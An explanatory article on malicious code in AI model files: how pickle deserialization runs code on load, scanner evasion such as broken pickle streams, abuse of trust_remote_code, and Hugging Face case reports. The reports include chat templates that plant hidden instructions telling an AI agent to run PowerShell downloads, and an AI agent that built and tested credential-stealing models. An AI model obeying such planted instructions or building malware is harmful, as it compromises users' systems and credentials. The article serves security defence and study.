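# Malicious code in AI model files and US federal malicious code controls

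## How a model file can run code when it is loaded

A model file holds the weights of a trained AI model, which are the numbers the model learned in training, and sometimes instructions for rebuilding the model around them. Developers share these files through public hubs, the largest of which is Hugging Face. Some common formats allow a file to run code on the computer that opens it, before anyone uses the model, and attackers have uploaded files that do this. US federal agencies must protect their systems against malicious code, and many of those systems may run only software from an approved list. Whether these rules cover a file of weights depends partly on what the computer does when it loads the file.

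### Why models travel as files

Training a model from scratch costs more than most engineers and companies can afford, so they start from a model that someone else has trained and either use it as it is or train it a little further for their own task. *PICKLEBALL* (Kellas, Li and colleagues, 2025) describes this as a supply chain. One engineer writes a program that trains a model and saves it to a file, and another, using the same software library, writes a program that loads the file. Developers also share trained models because they can do so while keeping the training data and algorithms private, according to *Never a dill moment* (2021), an article by engineers at the security company Trail of Bits.

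A running program holds a model as linked objects (layers, settings, large arrays of numbers) spread across memory. A disk or network connection can only take a sequence of bytes, so saving or sending the model requires serialization, which converts the objects into bytes. Deserialization rebuilds the objects from those bytes.

Most machine-learning work happens in Python, which has its own serialization format, called pickle. A programmer can save almost any object with one call, including instances of custom classes. JSON, the common text format for exchanging data, by default covers only some of Python's built-in types and no custom classes, according to Python's *pickle* manual page. Pickling also lets researchers stop a training run and resume it later. PyTorch, the leading library for building models, uses pickle as its default format for weights, according to Hugging Face's *Pickle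 Scanning*.

Pickle is still used more for convenience than out of need. Trail of Bits observed in 2021 that PyTorch already had functions for reducing a model to a plain dictionary of weights, which a much simpler format could store. But people were used to pickle by then, and Kellas and colleagues think that users' familiarity with PyTorch still keeps it in use.

### The pickle machine

A pickle file is a small program. Comments in Python's source code describe a pickle as "a program for a virtual pickle machine". The machine is an interpreter inside Python that reads a stream of instructions, called opcodes, and carries out each one once, in order, until it reaches one named STOP. It stores items in two places: the stack, a pile where opcodes add and remove items at the top, and the memo, a numbered store for items the program may need again.

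The manual page for *pickletools*, Python's tool for inspecting pickle files, lists the opcodes for a simple example, the pair of numbers (1, 2). PROTO declares the format version. BININT1 pushes the number 1 onto the stack, and a second BININT1 pushes the number 2. TUPLE2 removes both numbers and replaces them with the pair. BINPUT copies the pair into the memo. STOP ends the program, and the machine returns the item on top of the stack. None of these opcodes affects anything outside the machine.

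A pickle file can do harm even though its language has no loops, conditions or arithmetic. Trail of Bits adds that a pickle cannot rewrite itself as it runs, because the machine keeps its instructions apart from the data it can write to. The danger comes from a minority of opcodes that connect the machine to the rest of Python. *DITTO* (Qin, Li and colleagues, 2026) sorts these opcodes into three kinds of operation.

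- **Import.** The opcode supplies the name of a module and the name of something in it, and the machine fetches that function or class from the Python installation. This can be enough to cause harm, because Python runs a module's own code when it first imports the module.
- **Invoke.** The machine takes a function or class and a set of arguments from the stack, calls the one with the other, and pushes the result. REDUCE is the best-known opcode of this kind.
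- **Alter.** The machine changes an object that already exists, for instance by adding entries to a list or a dictionary. Usually the pickle has just created that object itself. It can also be one that belongs to the surrounding Python program, in which case the change may outlast the loading of the file.

Experts differ on which pickle opcodes they list as dangerous. Trail of Bits named two in 2021, GLOBAL (an import) and REDUCE. Hugging Face's page lists three, adding STACK_GLOBAL, a newer form of the import. The table in Qin and colleagues' paper lists sixteen. The longer list is the better guide to what a pickle can do, but most of the sixteen are also routine, so a tool that flagged every one would raise constant false alarms.

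### A harmless file, opcode by opcode

Hugging Face's engineers built a file to demonstrate these operations. They pickled one sentence, "my friend needs to know this", and inserted a few opcodes before the sentence to print a message. These opcodes use `exec`, a built-in Python function that runs text as Python code. The table shows how the stack changes as the file is loaded, with the top of the stack at the right.

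| Opcode | What the machine does | Stack afterwards |
|---|---|---|
| GLOBAL | Imports the function `exec` | `exec` |
| MARK | Places a marker | `exec`, marker |
| UNICODE | Reads a text, here a print command, and pushes it | `exec`, marker, command |
| TUPLE | Gathers everything above the marker into one set of arguments | `exec`, (command) |
| REDUCE | Takes off the arguments and the function, calls the function, pushes the result | empty value |
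| PROTO, FRAME | Reads the format version and the length of the next stretch | empty value |
| SHORT_BINUNICODE | Pushes the friend's sentence | empty value, sentence |
| MEMOIZE | Copies the sentence into the memo | empty value, sentence |
| STOP | Returns the top item | finished |

The message appears on the screen when the REDUCE opcode runs, while the file is still loading. The `exec` function leaves an empty value on the stack, and the remaining opcodes build the friend's sentence on top of it. The program that opened the file therefore receives the sentence it expected. If the inserted command had displayed nothing, the recipient would have had no sign that it ran.

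The trace also shows why the machine's lack of loops and conditions gives no protection. REDUCE calls an ordinary Python function, which can use the whole language and has the same access to files and networks as the person who opened the file. Hugging Face's engineers note that a pickle can refer to functions only by name and cannot contain a new one. An attacker can get around this limit by naming a built-in function that runs text as code and including the new code as text.

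In Trail of Bits' *Relishing new Fickling features for securing ML systems* (March 2024), the company's engineers saved a small image-recognition network with PyTorch and inserted a print command into the file. When they loaded the file with PyTorch's normal loading function, it printed the message. Since version 2.6, PyTorch has by default used a restricted loader that permits only listed functions, so loading the same file would now normally fail with an error. Python's own pickle loader has no such list unless a programmer writes one.

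Python's pickletools module can display a pickle's opcodes without running them. The pickle module's command looks almost the same and also displays a file's contents, but it loads the file to do so. Python's manual recommends pickletools for files from untrusted sources.

### Ordinary models need the same operations

Pickle needs its import and invoke opcodes for most of what people use it for, so removing them, though an obvious remedy, would make the format much less useful. When pickle saves an object, it stores the name of the object's class and the object's data, but not the class's code, so the loader has to find the class. Python's developers chose this design deliberately so that a programmer can fix a bug in a class and still load objects saved under the older version.

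Another example on Hugging Face's page, included there to make a different point, shows that even a harmless pickle file can import code, invoke it and alter objects. The example defines a class called `Data` with one field, sets the field to "42" and pickles the result. The file is only a few dozen bytes long, but it includes STACK_GLOBAL to import the class, NEWOBJ to create an object of it, SETITEM to put the value into a dictionary and BUILD to attach the dictionary to the object.

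Model libraries also use a Python feature that lets the author of a class decide how to rebuild its objects. The author writes a method named `__reduce__`, which returns a function and its arguments. Pickle writes both into the file on saving, and the machine calls the function with those arguments on loading. Kellas and colleagues give the example of a class for tensors, the arrays that hold a model's weights. Its `__reduce__` method names a function that opens a file of weights and returns a tensor. On loading, the machine imports that function, pushes its arguments and runs REDUCE, just as in the print demonstration but with a different function name. Even a sample class in the tutorial material in Python's manual acts on the computer at loading time, by reopening a text file on the disk and reading forward to the line where it had left off.

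The danger therefore comes from pickle's design rather than from a bug that a patch could remove. The loader works as its developers intended, and they warn at the top of the manual page that the module "is not secure" and advise readers to unpickle only data they trust. The risk was public knowledge by 2011, according to Kellas and colleagues. *ShadowPickle* (Pradhan, Nambiar and Soremekun, 2026) classifies it as CWE-502, the entry for deserialization of untrusted data in a public catalogue of software weaknesses. This is consistent with the manual, since the entry faults a program that feeds unvetted data to a loader.

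Responsibility then falls on whoever opens the file, and people have disagreed about whether that is reasonable. Trail of Bits reported its concerns to PyTorch's maintainers in January 2021. The maintainers replied that they would consider more warnings and that users had to work out for themselves where a model came from and whether to trust it. Trail of Bits thought this was not enough, partly because many users of models have no training in security. The objection has force because a downloader often has little to go on besides a cryptographic signature. A signature can prove who published a file, as Hugging Face's page explains, but not that the file is safe.

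Pickle's manual shows programmers how to override the step that looks up functions, so that the loader refuses any name outside a chosen list. None of the machine-learning libraries that Trail of Bits inspected in 2021 did this, and PyTorch introduced its restricted loader in November 2022. Choosing the list is difficult because, as Qin and colleagues stress, the same function can help rebuild a legitimate model in one file and carry out an attack in another. Some image-detection models rely on `getattr`, a built-in function that looks up any part of an object by name and that a cautious list would leave out. Hugging Face's *Third-party scanner*, a page about a scanner made by the security company JFrog, likewise reports that the code found in model files is not always malicious. The presence of code is therefore weak evidence that a file is malicious, and a defender has to judge what the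 code is for.

### Archives, and formats that hold only data

A model file can be a package with a pickle inside it. PyTorch's saving function produces a ZIP archive, in which a short pickle stream describes the model and separate entries hold most of the numbers. Other tools use TAR archives or compressed files. Qin and colleagues divide loading into stages, in which the library finds any pickle streams in the package, the pickle machine runs them, and the resulting objects make up the model. A large file may therefore be almost entirely inert numbers, while a tiny pickle stream determines what the computer does.

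File names are a poor guide to which files contain such a stream, so an agency that sorted incoming models by extension would misjudge many of them. Qin and colleagues collected popular files that had any of 13 extensions associated with pickle. The hub had no valid scan result for 1,266 of them, and the researchers checked those files themselves, in part by loading them in an isolated environment. Of these, 685 required pickle to load, 580 did not, and one was inaccessible.

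The same paper divides model formats into two families. Code-based formats, of which pickle is the main example, contain instructions for rebuilding objects. Data-based formats have a fixed layout, so the loader reads values into predefined places and has no instructions to follow. Data-based formats include Safetensors, which Hugging Face released in September 2022; GGUF, which dates from August 2023 and is used mainly to run language models on local machines; and Protocol Buffers, a general-purpose encoding from Google.

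The division is useful but imperfect. In 2021 Trail of Bits recommended ONNX, an exchange format that uses Protocol Buffers, as a way to avoid pickle. Kellas and colleagues note that ONNX, like the SavedModel format of Google's TensorFlow library, permits operations that an attacker could abuse in certain settings, although they know of no real attack. They also list TorchScript and HDF5 as formats that allow executable content or callbacks during loading. Both views of ONNX can be right, because reading the bytes of a data-based file may be safe even when the program then acts on what they describe in an unsafe way. Kellas and colleagues rate formats by how much their operations can express, which handles such cases better than a two-way split. Safetensors, which holds weight values and very little else, is near the low end of their scale, and pickle is at the high end.

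### Where malicious content can sit

The serialized stream is the first place to look for malicious content. As the print demonstration shows, code in the stream runs during loading, so the recipient only has to open the file.

Code or settings shipped with the weights can also cause code to run when a model is loaded. A model on a hub is usually a folder, which may also contain Python modules that define the model and configuration files that name further files to load. Pradhan and colleagues point out that the pickle machine can import modules that accompany a model as well as libraries already on the computer. A library may also run an accompanying module without using pickle. The weights can then be in a data-only format and pass every inspection while a separate file contains the attacker's code.

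Some content in a model file sits outside the part that rebuilds the model. A GGUF file usually includes a chat template, a small script that turns the conversation into the text given to the model. The software that runs the model has to execute that script. Python's loader ignores anything after the end of a pickle, so a file can have extra data there and still load normally. That data can be hidden code, but it does nothing until another program reads it.

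In all three places, the harm comes from code or hidden content that acts on the host computer. A backdoor trained into the weights instead changes the model's answers and needs no code. Trail of Bits' *Exploiting ML models with pickle file attacks* (2024) makes a similar distinction between attacks on an organization's systems and attacks on the model itself.

Code in a pickle stream and code in a separate Python module need different safeguards. Converting a model from pickle to Safetensors removes the instructions in the stream but leaves any accompanying Python module in place. A rule that covers "executable files" might cover the module but not the pickle. The rule's wording therefore matters as much as the file format for an agency that wants to bring in outside models.

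### Controls, baselines, overlays and the two meanings of "SI"

Much of that wording for US federal systems comes from Special Publication 800-53, a catalogue of security requirements, called controls, from the National Institute of Standards and Technology (NIST), the government's standards agency. NIST groups the controls into families. It also publishes three baselines, which are standard sets of controls for systems where a breach would have a low, moderate or high impact. An overlay adjusts a baseline for a particular kind of system. NIST is developing several overlays for AI, described on its project page *SP 800-53 Control Overlays for Super Intelligence Systems*. They are meant to address specific components of AI systems, such as model weights.

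Each control has a code made up of its family's initials and a number. Malicious code protection is SI-3, the third control in the System and Information Integrity family.

The second meaning dates from 29 September 2026, when President Trump signed an executive order to replace the term "Artificial Intelligence" (The White House, *Fact Sheet*, 2026). Agencies now write "Super Intelligence", or "SI", instead. The order applies to the executive branch's correspondence, websites, reports, policy documents and other non-statutory documents (Giella, *Trump's superintelligence rebrand causes confusion among federal agencies*, 2026). In the technology industry, superintelligence usually means a hypothetical intellect beyond human ability. But the order uses US law's existing definition of artificial intelligence, which covers any machine-based system that makes predictions, recommendations or decisions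 for objectives that people set, so an "SI system" in a federal document can be a simple image classifier.

Federal documents still use both "AI" and "SI". NIST renamed its overlay project on 20 October 2026 but did not change documents it had already issued, so its older documents use "AI" and its newer ones use "SI". Giella found both terms on a single State Department page and in an Energy Department announcement. This can confuse anyone searching federal documents for rules on model files, because an overlay for SI systems can adjust control SI-3, where "SI" has an unrelated meaning.

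## Malicious models found on public hubs: case reports

Security researchers have been finding malicious models on Hugging Face since at least 2024. The early ones were pickle files that gave someone else control of a computer as soon as it loaded them. In 2026 attackers also put code in Python scripts next to the weights and hid instructions in chat templates. The published reports describe these attacks in detail but identify very few victims, and some of the files may have been researchers' experiments.

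### Reverse shells in pickle files

JFrog, which sells tools for managing and scanning software, uses a system to examine new models on Hugging Face several times a day. In its 2024 report, *Data Scientists Targeted by Malicious Hugging Face ML Models with Silent Backdoor*, the company counted about 100 models with harmful payloads (code that an attacker wants to run on someone else's computer). PyTorch models were the largest group, followed by models for Keras, a library that works with Google's TensorFlow.

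The report's main example is goober2, a repository (a model's folder on the hub) that a new user, baller423, had uploaded. Its PyTorch file used pickle's `__reduce__` method to start a reverse shell during loading. In a reverse shell, the victim's computer connects to a machine the attacker controls and runs the commands the attacker types. The payload had one version for Windows and one for other operating systems. The repository was no longer on the hub when JFrog published the report.

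JFrog soon found the same payload under another account, star23, with only the attacker's network address changed. One copy's page had a warning not to download it. Users complained of a dangerous payload on another star23 model's page, and JFrog took the complaints to mean that the model had attacked those users. Hugging Face blocked that model after several such reports. At the time, Hugging Face scanned pickle files and marked suspicious ones as unsafe, but still let people download them.

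Nobody has established what the uploader wanted. JFrog suspected that researchers were responsible, because the address in goober2 belonged to a South Korean research network and because of the warning on the star23 page. But researchers normally prove that a file can run code by having it do something harmless, such as open the calculator, and JFrog objected that a working connection to a real address went well beyond that. To learn more, the company set up a honeypot, a decoy computer stocked with fake passwords, and let it connect to the attacker's server. The connection lasted a day, and no commands arrived.

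The figure of 100 needs similar caution, because far fewer of those models may have been real attacks. JFrog wrote that the count covered only models with real, harmful payloads and left out false positives. But in the same report, it wrote that most of the "malicious" payloads on the hub came from researchers and bug-bounty hunters (who earn rewards for finding flaws) trying to run code for seemingly legitimate purposes. JFrog's own team had uploaded one to show that Hugging Face's scan would miss it.

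A year later ReversingLabs, another software-security company, found two PyTorch models with reverse shells that Hugging Face's scan had not marked as unsafe. The company called the technique "nullifAI". The files' pickle streams were deliberately broken at a point after the payload. The pickle machine executes each opcode as it reaches it, so the reverse shell was already running when loading stopped with an error. According to CyberScoop's *Hugging Face platform continues to be plagued by vulnerable 'pickles'*, Picklescan, the tool Hugging Face used, checked whether a file was valid before looking for dangerous functions, so on a broken file it gave an error and missed the payload.

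The two models also used a different kind of archive from PyTorch's usual ZIP. Help Net Security's *Malicious ML models found on Hugging Face Hub* reported that Karlo Zanki, the ReversingLabs engineer who analysed them, thought this was probably why Picklescan had not flagged them. PyTorch's normal loading function could not open this kind of archive, so a victim would have had to unpack it some other way first, which few people looking for a model would bother to do. The models did not imitate a popular release, and Zanki judged that they looked more like a test of a new method than an attack in progress. The name of one, "ballr7", resembles the names JFrog had found the year before.

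ReversingLabs told Hugging Face about the models on 20 January 2025. The hub removed them within 24 hours, according to the Cloud Native Computing Foundation's entry *nullifAI*, and Picklescan's handling of broken files improved. But based on screenshots of the deleted pages, Help Net Security reported that the models appeared to have been online for more than eight months. The quick removal is therefore a poor guide to how long a malicious file can stay on the hub unnoticed.

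Other pickle cases look more plainly criminal. JFrog's Or Peles found a PyTorch file disguised as DeepSeek-R2, a model that users of the Chinese company DeepSeek were waiting for. The file installed XMRig, which mines cryptocurrency on the victim's computer. The official DeepSeek models use Safetensors, so the file format alone was a reason for suspicion. Peles's note, *Malicious DeepSeek‑R2 PyTorch Model Discovered Hosting XMRig Miner* (2024), is dated July 2024, but the year is probably an error for 2025, since the note mentions the popularity of DeepSeek-R1, which came out in January 2025. The security company Rapid7 also found PyTorch files on Hugging Face that installed remote access trojans, which let an attacker control a computer from a distance.

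### A fake OpenAI release

In April 2026 OpenAI released Privacy Filter, a model that finds and removes personal information in text. On 7 May researchers at HiddenLayer, which sells AI security products, found an imitation called Open-OSS/privacy-filter among the most popular repositories on Hugging Face. According to their report, *Malware Found in Trending Hugging Face Repository "Open-OSS/privacy-filter"* (2026), the imitation copied OpenAI's description of the model almost word for word. The main difference was an instruction to download the whole repository and run `start.bat` on Windows or the Python script `loader.py` on other systems.

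To appear normal, the script first created a dummy model and printed fake training results. It then called a function whose name suggested a routine file integrity check. The function fetched a command from a public text-sharing site and ran it in a hidden window using PowerShell, the command-line tool built into Windows. Because the command was stored on another site, the attacker could change it at any time without editing the repository.

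The command set off a chain of downloads that ended with an infostealer, a program that collects credentials and sends them to the attacker. It took saved passwords and login cookies from browsers, account data from the chat service Discord, cryptocurrency wallets and screenshots. It also tried to switch off Windows features that security software uses to spot malicious behaviour. On Linux and macOS the hidden command failed without showing an error, so it would not have stolen anything from users there or alerted them.

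The repository reached first place on Hugging Face's list of trending models, with about 244,000 downloads and 667 likes in under 18 hours. HiddenLayer considered these numbers almost certainly inflated. Of the 667 accounts that liked the repository, 657 had names in one of two machine-made patterns, one of which was a first name, a last name and three digits. Some of the same accounts followed a user called anthfu, who had uploaded six more repositories with a nearly identical script on 24 April. These repositories had names that imitated well-known models, and several included "GGUF", which might reassure a downloader even though the attack was in the script.

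Hugging Face removed the fake Privacy Filter after HiddenLayer reported it, and The Hacker News (2026) confirmed that Hugging Face had disabled access. HiddenLayer did not name any victims.

### Fake Qwen2 models that mined cryptocurrency

A campaign that Pluto Security uncovered in October 2026 offers better evidence of harm. *Хотели запустить Qwen2, а запустили криптоферму. На Hugging Face обнаружили массовую подмену* (Antipov, 2026) describes the security company's findings in detail, in Russian. Starting in September, an attacker used seven Hugging Face accounts to publish 31 malicious repositories disguised as small test versions of Qwen2, a language model from the Chinese company Alibaba. The attacker targeted owners of servers with graphics processors, which are useful for both running AI models and mining cryptocurrency.

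The attack depended on a setting called `trust_remote_code`, which allows the loading software to run any Python code that comes with a model. If the server's owner had switched it on, the attacker's script ran before any weights loaded. The most popular of the repositories, qwen2-tiny, contained no model. Its script installed a cryptocurrency miner, disguised it as a Linux system process, restarted it whenever someone stopped it, and deleted rival miners. Some versions opened a reverse shell. A later version could break out of a container, the isolated environment in which many servers run software, and take over the server.

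Hugging Face's automatic checks caught none of this. Antipov explains that the scanners from JFrog and Protect AI looked for known malware and dangerous file formats but did not detect what the Python code would do. Pluto Security discovered the first wave of uploads because the attacker had accidentally left backup files in a test account. Hugging Face and ModelScope, a Chinese hub, then deleted the accounts involved, but 19 more repositories appeared within days. When Pluto Security published its report, Hugging Face had blocked qwen2-tiny, but a copy under another account was still available.

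The repositories had more than 32,000 downloads in total, of which qwen2-tiny accounted for 28,412 by 28 October. Pluto Security warned that downloads do not equal infected servers, but it had stronger evidence of infections. The attacker's main cryptocurrency wallet had received about $5,000, by the company's estimate, and the researchers watched nine machines, apparently from a single cluster, start mining at the same moment. The mining stopped after about six minutes, perhaps because an administrator stepped in. Comments in simplified Chinese, servers hosted by Alibaba and the attacker's working hours led Pluto Security to suspect a Chinese-speaking criminal, though it could not identify anyone.

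### An AI agent that stole its own keys

On 24 November 2026 JFrog described a smaller campaign and concluded with high confidence that an AI agent had built, uploaded and tested the malicious models, according to *An AI Agent Built Hugging Face Malware, Then Leaked Its Own Keys* (2026), ThreatRoundup's summary of JFrog's report. The agent, ARTEX, is a tool for attacking computer systems and was running on OpenAI's GPT-5.4. A person was presumably directing it, but JFrog did not identify them.

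The agent first published a fake version of Meta's small language model Llama 3.2. The repository had three ways to run malicious code:

- A configuration file pointed to the attacker's Python modules, which would run if the user had switched on `trust_remote_code`.
- Two pickle files carried a copy of the same code.
- The chat template tried to break out of the restricted environment in which loading software normally runs templates.

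The payload collected passwords and access keys from the computer's environment settings, along with details of its hardware and running programs. It then uploaded them to the attacker's repository on Hugging Face. Many companies that use AI models allow their servers to connect to the hub, so the upload could pass for normal traffic.

Fourteen seconds after the agent uploaded the fake Llama model, the payload ran on the agent's own machine. JFrog judged this to be a test. The stolen data included the agent's OpenAI key, database password and task list, which showed that the agent was also running a phishing server. About five hours later, the same account, under a new name, published a supposed Mistral model. It contained only code, with no weights or pickle files, and Hugging Face's scanners did not flag it. Its payload searched for files and settings that seemed to belong to a particular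 platform for running models.

Hugging Face disabled all 13 of the account's repositories the same day. Eleven of them were test uploads or storage for stolen data, and JFrog found no sign that data from a real victim had arrived.

### Trojans and hidden instructions in GGUF files

Three days later, *GGUF LLM Models with Hidden Malware on Hugging Face Reached 2400+ Victims* (Düzgün, 2026) described five malicious GGUF models from two accounts, Mir2k and timdedid. Düzgün had found them for the security project Malspark by scanning the hub's 3.27 million public model repositories. All five were advertised as "uncensored" or "abliterated", terms for models altered to refuse fewer requests.

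Mir2k's two models had a Windows trojan called ollie attached after the weights, in a part of the file that the software for running GGUF models never reads, so the models worked normally. Mir2k uploaded them on 22 and 24 November with harmless chat templates. On 26 November, Mir2k replaced the templates with ones that contained an instruction to start every answer with a line of PowerShell. If a user copied and ran that line, it extracted the trojan from the model file and started it.

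ThreatRoundup's *Poisoned AI Models on Hugging Face Hid a RAT* (2026) reports that the trojan could steal passwords from three browsers, target two kinds of cryptocurrency wallet, record keystrokes, take pictures through the webcam, and mine cryptocurrency when the computer was idle. Antivirus programs and pickle scanners did not flag the files.

The timdedid models had a malicious template but no trojan. When a message contained the words "What is", the template added a fake system instruction that the user could not see. The instruction was meant to make an AI agent with PowerShell access download a script and run it in a hidden window. Cornelißen (2026), in *Trojaner in GGUF-Modellen auf Hugging Face*, notes that this works only if the model obeys and the agent has permission to run the command. Düzgün could not recover the script, so nobody knows what it did.

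Both attacks work only if a person or an agent runs a command that the template supplies, unlike a malicious pickle, which runs code on the computer when the file loads. Researchers had already demonstrated hidden instructions in GGUF templates in the laboratory, beginning with the company Pillar Security in July 2025. Düzgün found no earlier report of anyone combining such instructions with a program attached to the model file.

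The five models had 2,428 downloads by 27 November, with 1,946 for Mir2k's pair and 482 for the timdedid models. Düzgün's headline claimed more than 2,400 victims, although Düzgün acknowledges in the article that Hugging Face counts downloads, not people. The headline is also misleading because anyone who downloaded a Mir2k model before 26 November received the trojan without the template that would prompt them to start it.

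Cornelißen found that Hugging Face had disabled all five repositories by 29 November. A copy of a timdedid model, downloaded 173 times, was still available that day from Ollama, a popular program and library for running models locally. Cornelißen confirmed the match without downloading the file, by comparing its published fingerprint with the one in Düzgün's report.

### Pickle attacks continued in 2026

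The best-known cases up to 2025 used pickle, and the large campaigns of 2026 used scripts and templates, but attackers still used pickle in smaller cases in 2026. In March, someone uploaded a pickle file containing a reverse shell and, as in the October campaign, disguised it as a Qwen2 model. *Reverse Shell Malware Disguised as Qwen2 Model on Hugging Face* (2026) dates the discovery to three days after the upload. Hugging Face then removed the model.

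*Malicious ML Model Report* (Ali, May 2026) described another pickle case, found by an automated scan of new uploads. Loading either of two files in the test-lora-weights repository ran code that searched the computer for sensitive files and settings and connected to outside servers. Hugging Face had flagged the repository as unsafe but left it available, much as it did with suspicious pickles in 2024.

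| Case | Where the attack was | What had to happen |
|---|---|---|
| goober2 (2024) | Pickle stream | Someone loads the file |
| nullifAI (2025) | Broken pickle stream | Someone unpacks the archive and loads the pickle |
| Fake Qwen2 (March 2026) | Pickle stream | Someone loads the file |
| test-lora-weights (May 2026) | Pickle stream | Someone loads the file |
| Fake Privacy Filter (May 2026) | Separate script | Someone runs the script |
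| Fake Qwen2 campaign (October 2026) | Python code shipped with the model | Someone loads the model with `trust_remote_code` on |
| Fake Llama (November 2026) | Python code, pickle stream and chat template | Someone loads the model with `trust_remote_code` on, or uses unsafe loading or template software |
| Mir2k (November 2026) | Chat template and data after the weights | Someone runs the command that the model prints |
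| timdedid (November 2026) | Chat template | An agent obeys the hidden instruction |

Attackers seem to have added new methods while continuing to use pickle. They have good reason to look for alternatives, because PyTorch's default loader now blocks most malicious pickles and hub scanners focus on the format. The AI agent's uploads fit this explanation. Its fake Llama model included pickle files that an up-to-date copy of PyTorch would have blocked, and its fake Mistral model included none. But the newer methods require more action from the victim, who has to change a setting, run a script or paste a command.

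Some of the apparent change may also come from where researchers looked. JFrog's scanning in 2024 focused on model files, so it could easily have missed a malicious script in the same folder. Düzgün searched specifically for poisoned templates and hidden data in GGUF files. Such attacks could have been on the hub earlier without anyone noticing.

A rule against pickle files would have stopped goober2, but not the fake Privacy Filter or the October Qwen2 campaign.

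### Missing victims and uncertain motives

Case reports cannot show how common malicious models are, because they cover only the models researchers found. Several discoveries depended partly on luck. Pluto Security worked from backup files the attacker had forgotten, and JFrog learned much of what it knows about the AI agent from a mistake the agent made. The nullifAI models apparently went unnoticed for months despite being on the most closely watched hub.

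Attacks can also be hard to tell from tests. The repository *modelaudit-gguf-ssti-poc* contains a deliberately malicious GGUF file that a researcher submitted to a bug-bounty program. Its page warns people not to use the file and restricts access to the program's staff and scanner. A scan that counted every file capable of running an attack would include it. Evidence of profit or theft shows motive better than the code does. By that standard, the October mining campaign is the clearest criminal case, and goober2 remains doubtful.

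Most of the people who report these cases also sell or publish scanners. JFrog's 2024 report ends with an advertisement for its products, ReversingLabs promoted its scanning service alongside the nullifAI findings, and Düzgün released a free tool with the GGUF report. They have an interest in making the threat look large, and Düzgün's headline reflects this. The technical findings are more reliable than the headlines because several of the reports include file fingerprints that others can check, as Cornelißen did with the copy on Ollama. HiddenLayer also explained that the downloads behind its most dramatic number were probably fake.

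In all the cases described here, the attacker uploaded a new repository rather than altering a trusted publisher's model. A break-in at the hub itself could do far more damage. An autonomous AI agent got into Hugging Face's internal systems in July 2026, but the company said it had seen no evidence of tampering with public models, according to Axios' *Hugging Face says AI agent behind internal breach* (2026).

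None of these reports mentions an infected US government system, and no such case appears to be public. This is weak evidence that none has occurred, because the reports don't identify victims. They mention only a handful of complaints on a star23 page and nine unnamed machines that mined cryptocurrency for six minutes, so an affected federal agency could easily have gone unmentioned.

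## Hub-wide scans: how common pickle files and malicious models are

Several research teams have scanned large parts of Hugging Face because case reports can't measure how common pickle files and malicious models are. Some teams counted models that use pickle, a measure of exposure, and others counted models that contain malicious code. About one in eleven popular new repositories contains pickle files. Estimates for malicious models range from about one in 900 to one in 650,000, and much of that spread comes from differences in how the researchers counted.

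### Pickle in popular new models

Qin and colleagues conducted the most recent survey of exposure as groundwork for their scanner, DITTO. They collected 10,023 Hugging Face repositories dated between July 2025 and June 2026, each with more than 1,000 downloads a month. These repositories contained 10,125 files with an extension associated with pickle. The hub's own pickle scan had a valid result for 8,859 of the files, which the researchers took to mean that those files really used pickle. Their own checks confirmed another 685, for a total of 9,544 pickle-based files in 929 repositories (9.3% of those surveyed).

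Users who download models only from well-known publishers can still get pickle files. The most popular pickle-based model in the survey came from OpenAI and had 7.2 million downloads a month. NVIDIA and IBM had also published pickle-based models.

The hub had labelled 5,840 of the 8,859 scanned files "safe" (66%), 2,998 "caution" (34%) and 21 "unsafe" (0.2%). These labels depend mainly on which functions a file imports, so they are a poor guide to its author's intent. Qin and colleagues counted all 21 "unsafe" files as harmless when they later tested scanners. JFrog (2025) had earlier reviewed every model that the hub's pickle scanning marked "unsafe" and reported that more than 96% were false alarms. JFrog was launching a rival scanner on the hub at the time, so it had a reason to stress false alarms, but the 21 files in the later survey are consistent with its finding.

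The 9.3% figure includes every repository with a pickle file, even if the repository also has the same weights in Safetensors. Some of the 929 repositories may therefore be usable without running a pickle. But the survey did not cover Python scripts or poisoned chat templates, so the remaining 90.7% are not all free of code.

Two years earlier, pickle seemed far more common. In *Models Are Codes*, Zhao, Hou and colleagues (2024) examined nearly the whole hub in July 2024 and found that pickle-based formats made up over 55% of the model formats they counted. The two percentages aren't directly comparable, because Zhao and colleagues included old and unpopular models and counted formats, and one repository can have several formats. Some of the fall is probably real, since Safetensors was spreading over the same period, but the later survey covered only new models, so it can't show what happened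 to the old ones.

### Why older models kept their pickle files

In *An Empirical Study of Safetensors' Usage Trends and Developers' Perceptions*, Casey, Damian and colleagues (2025) studied those older models. They selected 1,032 repositories that existed before Safetensors came out in September 2022 and that their owners were still updating in 2024. They then checked each repository's history to see when its owner added or changed model files and in which format.

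Owners had added Safetensors files in 418 updates, 95.7% of which came from a conversion tool that Hugging Face provides. The tool makes a Safetensors copy of a PyTorch file and sends the owner a pull request, a proposal to add the copy to the repository. The original PyTorch files were still in 394 repositories, 98.7% of those that had converted, which implies that about 400 of the 1,032 repositories had converted. PyTorch's own saving function remained the most common way to store a model in every year up to 2024.

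Conversion therefore added a safer file but left the risky one in place. Software that loads the old file will still run its pickle stream.

Across the whole hub, people had used the conversion tool on 35,094 repositories. When Casey and colleagues checked, owners had accepted 13.9% of its pull requests, and 83.5% were still open. Hugging Face's own staff had 93% of their requests accepted, so the researchers suggest that developers outside the company either distrust the tool or don't want it. Another possible reason is that anyone can ask the tool to convert any public model, so many owners received a proposal they had never requested. Some may also have stopped maintaining their models. Acceptance rose from 12.7% of requests in 2023 to 30.6% in 2024.

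There is little direct evidence of owners' reasons, because only 27 pull requests had two or more comments from people. In these, owners wanted to test the new file before accepting it, and some reported corrupted files, files that would not load and models that performed worse after conversion. The researchers did not test whether Safetensors had caused these problems. One developer questioned the point of the format, and Hugging Face's staff replied by describing what an attacker could do with a pickle file.

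Casey and colleagues also read 418 discussions on programming forums and code-sharing sites. Many developers knew about pickle's dangers and wanted a safer format. Others mostly wanted to know how to load the new files or fix errors. One project switched safe saving off because its model could not be stored that way. Some people were persuaded more by speed than by security, including one developer who said the point of Safetensors was that it loaded much faster.

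An organization that prefers established models to new ones should therefore expect to meet pickle more often than 9.3% of the time.

### Counting malicious models

Zhao and colleagues also searched the hub for malicious models. Their tool, MalHug, ran for more than three months on a copy of Hugging Face kept by Ant Group, a Chinese financial technology company. It examined 705,991 model repositories, 133,058 of which contained only a description and a settings file.

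MalHug analyzes models without running them. It extracts the pickle instructions, looks for risky ones and turns them back into readable Python. Then it traces where data goes to reveal code that reads a computer's settings and passes them to a network connection. It also searches for known malicious patterns, such as the commands that open a reverse shell. For Keras models, it does much the same with Lambda layers, which let a model's author store custom Python code in the file. Experienced researchers reviewed the results by hand.

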